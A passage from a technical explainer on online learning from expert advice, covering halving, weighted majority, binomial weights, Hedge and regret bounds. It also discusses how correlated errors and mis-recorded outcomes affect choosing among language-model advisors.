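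In both cases, the chance of a mistake is at most the amount by which ½ log2 S falls. Since ½ log2 S starts at ½ log2 N and can't go below zero, the expected number of mistakes is at most ½ log2 N, or 1.5 for eight advisors.

When N is a power of two, no rule can guarantee fewer than ½ log2 N mistakes on average. The opponent can split the survivors evenly in each round and flip a fair coin to decide the outcome, so the learner has a 50% chance of being wrong in each of log2 N rounds, whatever it does. For other pool sizes, Brânzei and Peres calculate the exact value as ½(d − 1 + N/2^d), where d is log2 N rounded down. For six advisors this is 1.25, slightly below the 1.29 that ½ log2 N gives. They also prove that the value stays the same when questions have more than two possible answers, provided that the learner sees the correct one.

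### Pools that nearly have a perfect advisor

The main result of Brânzei and Peres is that the bound rises only slightly if the best advisor makes a few mistakes. They write ½ log2 N as log4 N. If the best advisor makes at most k mistakes, the best random rule makes at most

log4 N + k·(log4(log2(N+1)) + 4) + 1

mistakes on average. As long as k is small compared with log N, log4 N remains the largest term. They also give a tighter formula for small k and a lower bound that is close to it. For a pool of 2^20 advisors, about a million, the best possible worst case is 10 expected mistakes if one advisor is perfect. If the best advisor errs once, these formulas put it between 11.5 and 13.9.

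Multiplicative weights, the usual method for pools without a perfect advisor, picks an advisor at random to copy, and each mistake an advisor makes lowers its chance of being picked. The bound for this method starts with ln N, which is about 39% more than the log4 N above.

### How much randomness can help

Randomness can at most halve the worst-case number of mistakes. Any random rule has a deterministic version that always gives whichever answer the random rule was more likely to give. Whenever the deterministic version makes a mistake, the random rule had at least a 50% chance of making the same mistake, so the deterministic version makes at most twice the random rule's expected number of mistakes. The deterministic version of the vote-based rule is the halving algorithm, which makes at most log2 N mistakes.

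For some pools, randomness hardly helps. In the faulty-part pool, a deterministic learner can guarantee at most one mistake. An opponent can ask about the parts in turn and flip a coin to decide each outcome, stopping at the first yes. The opponent asks almost two questions on average, and the learner gets half of them wrong, so even a randomized learner expects to make almost one mistake. In the rope pool, however, randomness lowers the best guarantee from ten mistakes to an expected five.

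Filmus and colleagues explain this difference with a random version of the Littlestone dimension. In a tree that the pool shatters, a coin flip at each node decides which branch to follow. The randomized Littlestone dimension is half of the largest average path length among such trees, or half of the limit that the averages approach if no single tree is best. Paths in a tree may differ in length here, while the ordinary definition requires them to be equal. The faulty-part pool shatters a tree with one long path, along which every outcome is no, and short branches that end at each yes. With four parts, the average path length is 7/4, so the dimension is 7/8.

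They prove that this number is exactly the lowest expected number of mistakes that any rule can guarantee. One half of the proof is the opponent that flips coins while moving down the tree, since every learner expects half a mistake at each node. The other half is a random version of the Standard Optimal Algorithm. For each question, let R0 be the randomized dimension of the survivors that answer no, and R1 that of the survivors that answer yes. The learner answers yes with probability

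p = ½(1 + R1 − R0),

or with probability 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. Within the range, this choice makes p + R0 equal to (1−p) + R1. These are the learner's expected mistakes, including the current round, if the outcome is no and if it is yes, so the opponent gains nothing by preferring one outcome to the other.

A pool whose advisors can answer in any combination has the highest dimension, ordinary or randomized, of all pools of its size. A learner that knows nothing about its advisors must therefore allow for log2 N mistakes with a deterministic rule, or half that number on average with a random one. Filmus and colleagues show that when the expected number of mistakes is large, an opponent can force nearly all of them in about twice as many rounds, so limiting the number of rounds gives the learner little protection.

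### A lower average and a higher ceiling

A random rule has a lower expected number of mistakes than the halving algorithm, but it can make more if the draws go badly. In the even-split sequence with eight advisors, the vote-based rule makes 1.5 mistakes on average but makes all three in one run out of eight. In the single-dissenter sequence, it could follow the dissenter every time and make seven mistakes. The chance is only about 1 in 145,000, but the halving algorithm never makes more than three mistakes.

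A learner that wants to guarantee at most log2 N mistakes can still flip a coin when the vote is tied and follow the majority otherwise, since the halving bound holds however it breaks ties. This lowers the average number of mistakes by less than the other random rules do, because an opponent can avoid ties and arrange narrow majorities that are wrong.

| Rule | Worst average, 8 advisors | Most possible, 8 advisors | Worst average, 1,024 advisors | Most possible, 1,024 advisors |
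|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Majority, coin flip in a tie | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Random survivor | 1.72 | 7 | 6.51 | 1,023 |
| Vote-based rule | 1.5 | 7 | 5 | 1,023 |

The averages also assume that the opponent doesn't know the random draws. This is reasonable for the weather, which doesn't react to forecasts. An opponent that knows the draws can force as many mistakes on a random rule as on a deterministic one.

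## Checking whether the pool contains a perfect advisor

The log2 N bound and its randomized versions assume that the pool contains a perfect advisor. If every advisor has been eliminated and the learner recorded the outcomes correctly, this assumption is false, but no number of rounds can prove it true.

If a pool has no perfect advisor, a learner that keeps making mistakes soon finds out, since a pool of 1,024 advisors is empty after at most eleven mistakes. But while the learner answers correctly, the lack of a perfect advisor can go undetected for a long time. If ten advisors err independently, each in 1% of rounds, the last one makes its first mistake after about 290 rounds on average.

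### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an advisor has answered n questions, all correctly. If its error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of this is (1−p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report series of operations without complications.

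After 300 correct answers in a row, an advisor's error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the advisor would make about ten errors in the next 1,000 rounds.

The rule applies to an advisor that the learner chose before seeing its record. Survivors of a large pool need a stricter test, because some of them will have been lucky. If 1,000 advisors each err independently in 1% of rounds, about 49 will get through 300 rounds without an error, though none is perfect. To be 95% confident about every survivor at once, the learner has to raise the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 3.3%.

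How likely an advisor is to be perfect depends partly on what we believed beforehand, so we can't work it out from an upper limit on its error rate alone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. If doctors start from the older agent's known risk of 0.15%, with a wide margin of uncertainty, their estimate for the new agent falls to 0.022%. The estimate never reaches zero because their starting beliefs spread smoothly over all possible risks and give no weight to a risk of exactly zero.

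A learner can therefore conclude that an advisor is probably perfect only if it gives perfection a positive probability from the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) takes this approach to software, separating the probability that a program has no faults from the probability that a faulty one fails when used. Suppose an advisor is either perfect or has an error rate of 0.1%, with equal probability. After 1,000 correct answers, the probability that it is perfect rises from 50% to 73%, and the probability that it will get the next 1,000 right is 83%. But if the alternative to perfection is an error rate of 0.001%, the same 1,000 correct answers raise the probability of perfection only to 50.2%.

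Examining how an advisor works gives better grounds for believing it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a safety system with two components. One is ordinary software, for which engineers can claim only a low failure rate. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that they can plausibly claim it is perfect. That case is hard to make for a human expert or a large language model.

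### The chance that someone stays right

The halving bound holds if one advisor is right in every round the learner plays, even if that advisor would have erred later. This is still a demanding condition. An advisor that errs independently with probability 0.1% in each round has a probability of 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, of making no errors in 1,000 rounds.

A larger pool is more likely to contain a perfect advisor. With five such advisors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes no mistakes in 1,000 rounds is 1 − 0.63^5, or about 0.90. Over 10,000 rounds, each advisor's chance falls to about 1 in 22,000, and the learner would need about 51,000 advisors to have a 90% chance that at least one makes no mistakes. The halving bound for a pool that size is 15 mistakes, while a single advisor with this error rate makes only ten on average. Adding advisors of equal quality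 is therefore a poor strategy for a long game. A large pool helps more if the advisors' quality varies and one may be far better than the rest.

### When advisors make the same mistakes

These calculations assume independent errors, but language models often err on the same questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known correct choices. Each model was right on 91–93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

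A single question that every advisor gets wrong empties the halving algorithm's list, so the frequency of such questions matters most. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. If each model had failed half of the problems independently of the others, they would all have failed the same one about once in 10^20 problems. The 95% confidence interval for Chen's figure is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because it is based on only 17 cases.

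Chen explains the pattern with a simple model. A fraction of questions defeats every advisor, and on the rest the advisors err independently. A larger pool makes it less likely that everyone errs on an ordinary question, but it does nothing about the questions that defeat everyone. If we apply this model to advisors with an error rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one has a clean record after 1,000 rounds is as follows:

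| Share of each advisor's errors that all advisors make | One advisor | Five advisors | Limit for any number of advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| A tenth | 37% | 84% | 90% |
| Half | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% | 37% |

When the advisors share half of their errors, increasing the pool from one advisor to five raises the chance that it contains a perfect one from 37% to 60%, and a million more advisors would add only about one percentage point.

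The pairwise correlations between advisors aren't enough to work out this limit. Chen proves that pools of three or more advisors can have identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations, but all fail together at different rates. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted that all 67 models would fail together 2.1% of the time, less than half the observed rate. The learner does better to test all the candidates on old questions with known answers and count how many they all get wrong. If they all get even one question wrong, and its recorded answer is correct, the pool contains no perfect advisor.

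### Which advisors to add

Adding candidates to the pool raises the chance of having a perfect advisor only if the new candidates get right some of the questions that the others get wrong. Doubling the pool adds only one mistake to the bound, so it seems sensible to include every available candidate that might do this.

Choosing models from different companies reduces their shared errors only slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Being from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Hossain's team found that the errors of leading models from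 different companies were about as correlated as those of models from one company.

Correlations between leading models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were much lower, at about 0.07. This independence can help when averaging opinions, but it doesn't help find a perfect advisor. The small models were right only 66% of the time, and an advisor that accurate has less than a 2% chance of getting through ten rounds without a mistake. To be useful, a new advisor has to be very accurate and reach its answers in a different way, for example by measuring or calculating something that the other advisors guess.

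Another option is to combine advisors that are right on different questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the best single model was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 on 84.3%. A composite advisor that picked a correct model whenever there was one would be nearly perfect. Chen tried four ways of building such a composite for a mixed set of questions. The most successful was right on 90.6% of them, and the best single model on 90.1%.

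### Wrong and disputed outcomes

Even if the pool contains a perfect advisor, one wrongly recorded outcome removes it from the list permanently. If the learner records 1% of outcomes wrongly, the perfect advisor has only a 37% chance of staying on the list for 100 rounds. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an audit that flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key for a set of estimation questions as possible errors. If all of those were errors, a perfect advisor would have about a one-in-three chance of staying on the list for 20 such questions.

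The effect of a wrongly recorded outcome depends on how the survivors voted. If they all agreed and the recorded outcome contradicts them, the list becomes empty in a single round. If those advisors had been right for many rounds, the user should check the outcome before giving up on the pool. If the survivors disagreed, the wrong record removes those who were right and keeps the others. Nothing looks unusual at first, because some advisors are still on the list, but they may err in later rounds until none is left. The user can correct the record and rebuild the list only if they have kept every answer and outcome, not just the names of the survivors.

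A learner can cope with random recording errors, but not by removing an advisor after a single apparent mistake. *Robust Online Classification* (2023) studies a learner that sees outcomes with random errors but is scored against the true outcomes. For a finite class of hypotheses, the paper gives a mistake bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, even though the number of wrong records does.

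Some questions have no agreed answer, so there is no correct outcome to record. In the test by Manrique and his team, all 15 models were marked wrong on five questions. One of these was about when criminal law begins to protect life, on which legal scholars disagree, and another was ambiguous. A user may notice that the same question receives different outcomes on different days, or that two people recording the outcomes separately disagree. If one person records everything, there may be no visible sign. The surviving advisors will be those who share that person's opinions, and the user may mistake this for accuracy. Having a second person record a sample of the outcomes would reveal the problem, and the learner can then leave disputed questions out of the game.

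### Changes in the advisors or the questions

An advisor may also be right for years and then start making mistakes. A doctor may not keep up with new research, or a company may replace a model with a new version under the same name. The world can also change while the advisor stays the same. Manrique and his team asked 15 models about a 2024 ruling of Colombia's Constitutional Court, and only one answered correctly. They attribute the wrong answers to the ruling being too recent for the models' training data.

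If such a change affects several advisors, survivors with long clean records will begin to err at around the same time. If it affects only one, that advisor's first error looks like any other mistake. A user who knows that an advisor has changed is safer treating it as a new one, since its old record is weak evidence about the new version. The halving algorithm also can't benefit when an advisor improves after being struck off. Littlestone and Warmuth's rule for advisors that change avoids this by never letting an advisor's weight fall below a set minimum, so the advisor can regain influence later.

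An imperfect advisor is hardest to detect when it errs only on kinds of question that have not yet come up. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a program may pass a long series of tests because all the inputs were easy for it. The rule of three does not detect this problem, because it assumes that future questions resemble past ones.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply from one dataset to another. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models that averaged 92% on the first set of pairs averaged only 71% on a second set, from a dataset about safety. Changing the form of a question can also lower accuracy. Chen took 79 multiple-choice science questions, each answered correctly by at least one model, and asked them again without the answer options. Every model was then wrong on ten of them.

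One precaution is to keep a separate record for each kind of question. An advisor with 300 correct answers has an error rate of at most about 1% on the mixture of questions it has seen. If only ten of them were about heart disease, its error rate on that topic could still be as high as 26%. The precaution works only if the user knows which differences between questions matter, and it fails if an advisor behaves well only while the stakes are low.

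## When the best advisor also errs

If every advisor eventually errs, the halving algorithm removes them all and leaves the learner with none to follow. This case needs a rule whose mistake bound depends on k, the number of mistakes the best advisor makes. With 16 advisors and k = 3, the simplest rule guarantees at most 19 mistakes, and a more careful one guarantees at most 12. If the learner answers partly at random, its expected number of mistakes can be kept below eight.

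### Restarting the halving algorithm

The simplest repair is to put all N advisors back on the list whenever it becomes empty. Each of the learner's mistakes removes at least half of the list, so a full list lasts for at most ⌊log2 N⌋ + 1 mistakes, where the brackets mean rounding down. By the time it is empty, every advisor has erred at least once since the last restart, including the best one. The best advisor errs only k times altogether, so the list can become empty at most k times. After the last restart at least one advisor survives, so the learner makes at most ⌊log2 N⌋ further mistakes. The total is at most

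k(⌊log2 N⌋ + 1) + ⌊log2 N⌋.

For 16 advisors and k = 3, this is 3 × 5 + 4 = 19. An opponent can force all 19 mistakes. It splits the survivors evenly four times, so that only the best advisor is left, and then lets that advisor err. After doing this three times, it forces four more mistakes on the new list.

Each mistake by the best advisor can therefore lead to five mistakes by the learner in this pool, and 11 in a pool of 1,024. The rule is wasteful because it discards the advisors' records at each restart, so an advisor that erred once and one that erred in every round return to the list with equal votes.

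### Weighted majority

The weighted majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth remembers how often each advisor has erred. The learner chooses a factor β, which can be zero or any positive number below one, and gives every advisor a weight of 1. Every round then has three steps:

1. Add up the weights of the advisors that answer yes, and of those that answer no.
2. Give the answer with the larger total. If the totals are equal, give either answer.
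3. See the outcome, and multiply the weight of every advisor that answered wrongly by β.

With β = 1/2, an advisor that has made three mistakes has a weight of 1/8, so eight such advisors together have as much influence as one that has made none. If one of 16 advisors has made at least four fewer mistakes than each of the others, it outvotes all of them combined, because each of the other 15 has at most 1/16 of its weight.

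The proof of the mistake bound resembles the one for halving, with the total weight W in place of the number of survivors. When the learner errs, the advisors that were wrong hold at least half of W. Their weight shrinks by the factor β and the rest stays the same, so W falls to at most (1+β)/2 of its previous value. W starts at N, and after M mistakes it is at most N((1+β)/2)^M. It can't be less than the weight of the best advisor, which is β^k after k mistakes. Therefore β^k ≤ N((1+β)/2)^M, and taking logarithms gives

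M ≤ (ln N + k ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1+β)).

With β = 0, the rule is the halving algorithm. In that case, the bound is log2 N if k is also 0, but if k is above 0, the best advisor's weight falls to zero and the formula gives no bound. With β = ½, the bound is about 2.41(log2 N + k). For 16 advisors and k = 3, this is 16.9, so the learner makes at most 16 mistakes.

A small β quickly reduces the weight of poor advisors, but it also sharply reduces the best advisor's weight each time that advisor errs. *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1994) shows how to find the β that gives the lowest mistake bound. If that lowest bound is m, then β = k/(m−k). For 16 advisors and k = 3, m is 14.75 and β is about 0.26, so the learner makes at most 14 mistakes.

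They also report that the lowest value is at most 2k + 2√(k ln N) + log2 N. When k is large compared with log N, each mistake by the best advisor therefore adds about two to the bound. A learner can get close to this rate by choosing β close to 1, but Littlestone and Warmuth warn that the ln N term then becomes very large, because poor advisors lose their influence slowly.

Having several good advisors lowers the bound. If s advisors make at most k mistakes each, the total weight never falls below s·β^k, so ln N in the formula becomes ln(N/s). The bound is the same for four good advisors out of 16 as for one out of four.

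### Binomial weights

The journal version of the same paper, by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996), returns to the halving algorithm and applies it to a larger pool. If the learner knows that there will be T rounds and that the best advisor will make at most k mistakes, it can create a variant of each advisor for every set of at most k rounds. The variant reverses the advisor's answers in those rounds and keeps the rest. One variant of the best advisor reverses exactly the wrong answers, so it is perfect, and the learner can run the halving algorithm on the pool of variants.

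The number of variants grows with T, and so does the mistake bound. A conservative learner, which removes variants only after its own mistakes, can avoid this growth. Its list doesn't change in the rounds it gets right, so the variants only have to differ in the rounds it gets wrong.

In the pool of 16 advisors with k = 3, suppose the learner prepares for 13 mistakes of its own. There are 1 + 13 + 78 + 286 = 378 ways to choose at most three of those mistakes, so the 16 advisors have 6,048 variants in total. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining variants, so 13 mistakes would leave at most 6,048/8,192, which is less than one. But at least one variant of the best advisor always survives, so the learner makes at most 12 mistakes.

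In general, the bound is the largest whole number q for which

q ≤ log2 N + log2(C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k)),

where C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of q. For q = 12 the right-hand side is 12.2, and for q = 13 it is only 12.6.

We can also interpret this formula by supposing that N advisors answer q questions by flipping coins. The bound is the largest q for which the expected number of advisors who make at most k mistakes is at least one. If a learner has made more mistakes than this, the best advisor has done better than we would expect from the luckiest of N coin flippers.

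The learner can calculate how many variants each advisor has left without listing them, and use that number as the advisor's weight. These weights are sums of binomial coefficients, which is why Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call the rule binomial weighting. In the example, each advisor starts with 378 variants. After the learner's first mistake, an advisor that was right has 299 left and an advisor that was wrong has 79. The ratio of 79 to 299 is 0.26, about the same as the best fixed β for weighted majority.

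The penalty becomes milder as the learner makes more mistakes. An advisor that was right in the first six rounds the learner got wrong has 42 variants left after the seventh such round if it is right again and 22 if it is wrong, a ratio of 0.52. An advisor that has already erred in three such rounds has one variant left, and loses it the next time it and the learner are both wrong.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the bound for binomial weights is at least as good as the weighted majority bound for every β. If the pool is very large compared with k, the binomial weights bound is also within one mistake of the best that any deterministic rule can guarantee. They show this by comparing the learner's problem with a guessing game proposed by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. One player thinks of a number between 1 and N, and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions, which the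 first player may answer falsely up to k times. Each number represents an advisor, and an answer that would be a lie if that number were the secret one counts as a mistake by that advisor. An opponent can use a questioning strategy that works in Ulam's game to split the advisors so that the learner keeps making mistakes.

Binomial weighting requires the learner to set a limit on k in advance, which is a drawback in practice. If the limit is too low, the learner may run out of variants and have to start again with a higher limit.

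### The bounds for 16 advisors

The table below compares the guarantees for a pool of 16 advisors. The last column gives a lower bound for every deterministic rule, provided the advisors can answer in any combination.

| Mistakes by the best advisor (k) | Halving with restarts | Weighted majority, β = ½ | Weighted majority, best β | Binomial weights | No deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than |
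|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 19 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 54 | 33 | 33 | 29 | 24 |
| 100 | 504 | 250 | 236 | 223 | 204 |

When the best advisor makes only one mistake (k = 1), halving with restarts has a better guarantee than weighted majority with β = ½. Its guarantee becomes worse than weighted majority's as k grows, because each further mistake by the best advisor adds five to its bound and only 2.4 to the other bound. A β of ½ is close to the best value for k = 10, so choosing the best β matters most when k is very small or very large.

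A proven upper bound may be higher than the number of mistakes a rule can make. With three advisors, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues find that weighted majority with any positive β below ½ makes at most 2k + 1 mistakes, which is the best possible bound. The general formula gives a higher bound even for the best β, and the gap grows with the square root of k. A learner with a small pool should therefore not choose β from the formula alone.

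### Why deterministic rules err twice as often

The lower bound is 2k + 4 in every row of the table. The 2k comes from pairs of advisors that always disagree, such as one that always answers yes and one that always answers no.

However a deterministic learner weights the two advisors, an opponent can contradict it for 2k + 1 rounds. The better advisor makes at most k mistakes in those rounds, and the opponent can then let that advisor be right in all later rounds.

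In a larger pool, the opponent can first split the advisors evenly until only two have made no mistakes. This takes ⌊log2 N⌋ − 1 rounds, and the learner errs in all of them. The opponent then uses the remaining two advisors to force another 2k + 1 mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth use this argument to prove that the opponent can force 2k + ⌊log2 N⌋ mistakes in total, which is ten for 16 advisors and k = 3.

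A factor of two can make a guarantee worthless. Filmus and colleagues point out that a 25% error rate for a randomized learner corresponds to 50% for a deterministic one, which is no better than flipping a coin.

### Multiplicative weights

A learner can avoid the factor of two by answering partly at random. The multiplicative weights rule uses the same weights as before, but in each round the learner draws one advisor with probability proportional to its weight and gives that advisor's answer. The learner then multiplies the weight of every advisor that was wrong by β, whether or not its own answer was right. As with other random rules, we assume the opponent knows the weights but not the result of the draw.

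Suppose the advisors that are wrong in a round hold a fraction p of the total weight. The learner errs with probability p, and the total weight shrinks by the factor 1 − (1−β)p. The logarithm of the total weight therefore falls by at least (1−β)p. Over the whole game it can fall by at most ln N + k ln(1/β), from ln N at the start to the logarithm of the best advisor's final weight. Adding up the values of p gives the learner's expected number of mistakes:

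E[M] ≤ (k ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1−β).

For 16 advisors and k = 3, the best choice is β ≈ ⅓, which gives 9.1 expected mistakes.

Freund and Schapire extend the rule beyond yes/no questions and call it Hedge in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1995). Their example is a gambler who lets several friends bet on horse races for him and divides his money among them before each race. Each friend's loss can be any number from 0 to 1, and the gambler's loss is the average of his friends' losses, weighted by their shares of the money. The same bound holds for his total loss, with the smallest total loss of any friend in place of k. Because he divides the money instead of drawing one friend at random, the bound applies to his actual loss as well as to an average over draws.

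For yes/no questions, the learner can do better by favouring the heavier side of the vote. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, in *How to Use Expert Advice*, describe a family of rules that do this. One of them is easy to state. If the heavier side holds a fraction x of the weight, the learner gives that side's answer with probability

1 + ln(x + β(1−x)) / (2 ln(2/(1+β))).

With β = 0, this is the vote-based rule for a pool with a perfect advisor. The expected number of mistakes is at most half the weighted majority bound for the same β, a result credited to Vovk. For 16 advisors and k = 3, the weighted majority bound is 14.75, so the expected number of mistakes is at most about 7.4. No randomized rule can guarantee fewer than five expected mistakes, because randomness can at most halve the ten mistakes that an opponent can force on a deterministic learner.

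Could a random rule always achieve half of the binomial weights bound, plus a constant? This question was open for almost 30 years until Filmus and colleagues showed that the answer is no. If D is the binomial weights bound, the best random rule makes D/2 expected mistakes plus an extra term of order at most √D, and with two advisors the extra term really is that large. They also give the size of the best guarantee for every pool and every k:

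k + Θ(√(k log N) + log N),

where Θ means that the expression in brackets is correct up to a constant factor. The learner has to make about as many mistakes as the best advisor, and the expression in brackets is the price of not knowing which advisor that is. When the best advisor errs often, this price is small compared with k.

Littlestone and Warmuth also bound the probability that a learner makes many more mistakes than expected, if it makes an independent draw in every round and the outcomes don't depend on the draws. When the expected number of mistakes is at most b, the probability of making more than (1+a)b mistakes is at most e^(−a²b/3), for any a between 0 and 1. In the pool of 16, where the expected number is 9.1, the probability of making 19 or more mistakes is at most about 5%.

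### Regret over many rounds

Regret is the learner's number of mistakes minus the best advisor's. If the learner knows the number of rounds T in advance, it can choose β to keep the expected regret low whatever the advisors do.

Write β as e^(−η), where η is called the learning rate. A more careful estimate of how fast the total weight falls, using a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, shows that the regret is at most

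ln N / η + Tη / 8.

The first term is the cost of learning slowly and the second is the cost of reacting too strongly to single mistakes. They are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the expected regret is then at most

√(T ln N / 2).

For 10,000 rounds and 16 advisors, η is 0.047 and β is 0.954, so one mistake reduces an advisor's weight by less than 5%. On average over its draws, the learner makes at most about 118 more mistakes than the best advisor, or 1.2 percentage points per round. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a slightly different formula for their own rule, which gives 121 mistakes. The per-round bound would be 12 points after a hundred rounds and 0.12 after a million. The regret keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

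An opponent can force nearly this much regret by flipping coins. Suppose the outcomes and all 16 advisors' answers are random. Any learner then expects to make 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. The luckiest advisor makes about 4,912 on average, so the learner's expected regret is about 88. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use this construction in *How to Use Expert Advice* to prove that no rule can improve on √(T ln N / 2) by a constant factor when N and T are both large. With just two advisors that always disagree, random outcomes still give any learner an expected regret of about 40 over 10,000 rounds.

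The learner can get a better guarantee if it knows that the best advisor errs rarely. Freund and Schapire show that if the best advisor makes at most K mistakes, setting β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln N / K)) keeps Hedge's regret below √(2K ln N) + ln N. For K = 100 and 16 advisors, the bound is about 26, however many rounds there are.

### A weaker promise

The bound on the learner's mistakes rises with k, the number of mistakes the best advisor makes. If that advisor keeps making mistakes for as long as the game lasts, there is no bound on the learner's mistakes.

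Suppose the best of 16 advisors is wrong in 1% of rounds. Over a million rounds, it makes 10,000 mistakes, and a learner that uses Hedge with a well-chosen β makes at most about 10,240 on average. This is close to the best possible with these advisors. But if one advisor had been perfect, the halving algorithm would have made at most four mistakes in the same rounds. A regret bound also doesn't measure the quality of the pool. If every advisor is wrong half of the time, a learner with low regret will be wrong about half of the time too.

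The learner's results now depend mainly on its best advisor's accuracy, and much less on the size of the pool. Doubling the pool from 16 to 32 raises the regret bound for 10,000 rounds from 118 to 132. Adding 16 new candidates is therefore worthwhile if one of them is likely to make at least 14 fewer mistakes than the current best advisor, an improvement of only 0.14 percentage points.

### Choosing β when k is unknown

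The learner rarely knows k, the number of mistakes its best advisor will make. It can still use a single value of β throughout, because the bound for that value holds for every k. The table gives upper bounds on the expected number of mistakes for a learner using multiplicative weights with 16 advisors. The first value of β is best for k = 3, the second is best for k = 100, and the third is the value for 10,000 rounds when nothing is known about k.

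| Mistakes by the best advisor (k) | β = ⅓ | β = 0.8 | β = 0.954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 14 | 60 |
| 3 | 9 | 17 | 63 |
| 100 | 169 | 125 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 1,652 | 1,130 | 1,084 |

Choosing β too high adds only a limited number of mistakes. With β = 0.954, a learner whose pool turns out to contain a perfect advisor may make 60 mistakes instead of four, but that number doesn't keep growing as the game goes on. With β = ⅓, each mistake by the best advisor adds 1.65 to the bound for as long as the game lasts. In a long game with little known about the advisors, a β that is too high is therefore safer than one that is too low. In a short game, lower values are better because 60 mistakes are too many to make while finding the best advisor.

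A learner that knows neither k nor T can start with a low guess for k and raise it when necessary. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analyse such a rule in *How to Use Expert Advice*. The learner sets β for its current guess and adds up its probability of being wrong in each round. If the total exceeds the bound for that guess, every advisor must have made more mistakes than the guess allowed. The learner then resets all the weights and multiplies its guess by about 2.6. Because the guesses grow quickly, the last one or two account for most of the regret. The main term of the regret is about 3.3 times √(k ln N), while a learner that knows k in advance can keep it to √(k ln N).

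Littlestone and Warmuth suggest raising β gradually, particularly when the outcomes are noisy. The worst advisors then lose most of their influence in the early rounds, and later mistakes reduce an advisor's weight by less. Binomial weighting does something similar automatically, although it needs an upper bound on k.

If a perfect advisor seems likely but not certain, the learner can start with the halving algorithm and switch to weighted majority if the list becomes empty. The halving bound still holds if there is a perfect advisor. Otherwise, the learner makes at most ⌊log2 N⌋ + 1 mistakes before switching, or five with 16 advisors, and by then the best advisor has made at least one of its k mistakes. In *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class*, Sharma and Murthy (2019) also propose combinations of halving and weighted majority for learners that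 usually, but not always, have a perfect advisor.

### Corrupted outcomes and advice

Rules that tolerate mistakes by the best advisor also tolerate errors in the records. If r of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a perfect advisor appears to make r mistakes, so the learner can set k = r. Suppose one of 16 advisors is perfect and three recorded outcomes are wrong. A learner that uses binomial weights with k = 3 makes at most 12 mistakes according to the record. At most three other mistakes can appear correct because of the wrong records, so the learner makes at most 15 in total.

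Random recording errors do less damage than errors chosen by an opponent. Suppose that each of 10,000 outcomes has a 10% chance of being recorded wrongly, and that the learner uses multiplicative weights with β = 0.954. The perfect advisor appears to make about 1,000 mistakes. A wrong answer is recorded as wrong 90% of the time, and a right answer 10% of the time. Each real mistake by the learner therefore adds 0.8, on average, to the gap between its recorded mistakes and the perfect advisor's. The expected gap is at most 118, so the learner makes at most 118/0.8, or about 147, real mistakes on average.

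Corrupted advice affects the bound only if it comes from the best advisor. An attacker who controls 15 of 16 advisors can't make the learner exceed its bound as long as the sixteenth still makes at most k mistakes. If the attacker can alter the sixteenth advisor's answers before they reach the learner, each altered answer counts as another mistake by that advisor. When k is already large, each additional mistake raises the bound by about two for a well-tuned deterministic rule and by a little more than one for a randomized rule.

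Corrupted outcomes can do more harm when the advisors learn from them. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the example of an advisor that sees the first outcome and predicts it in every later round. If all the true outcomes are the same, this advisor makes at most one mistake. But if the first outcome is recorded wrongly, the advisor is wrong in every later round, so one bad record causes an unlimited number of mistakes. No choice of β can help if this is the only advisor.

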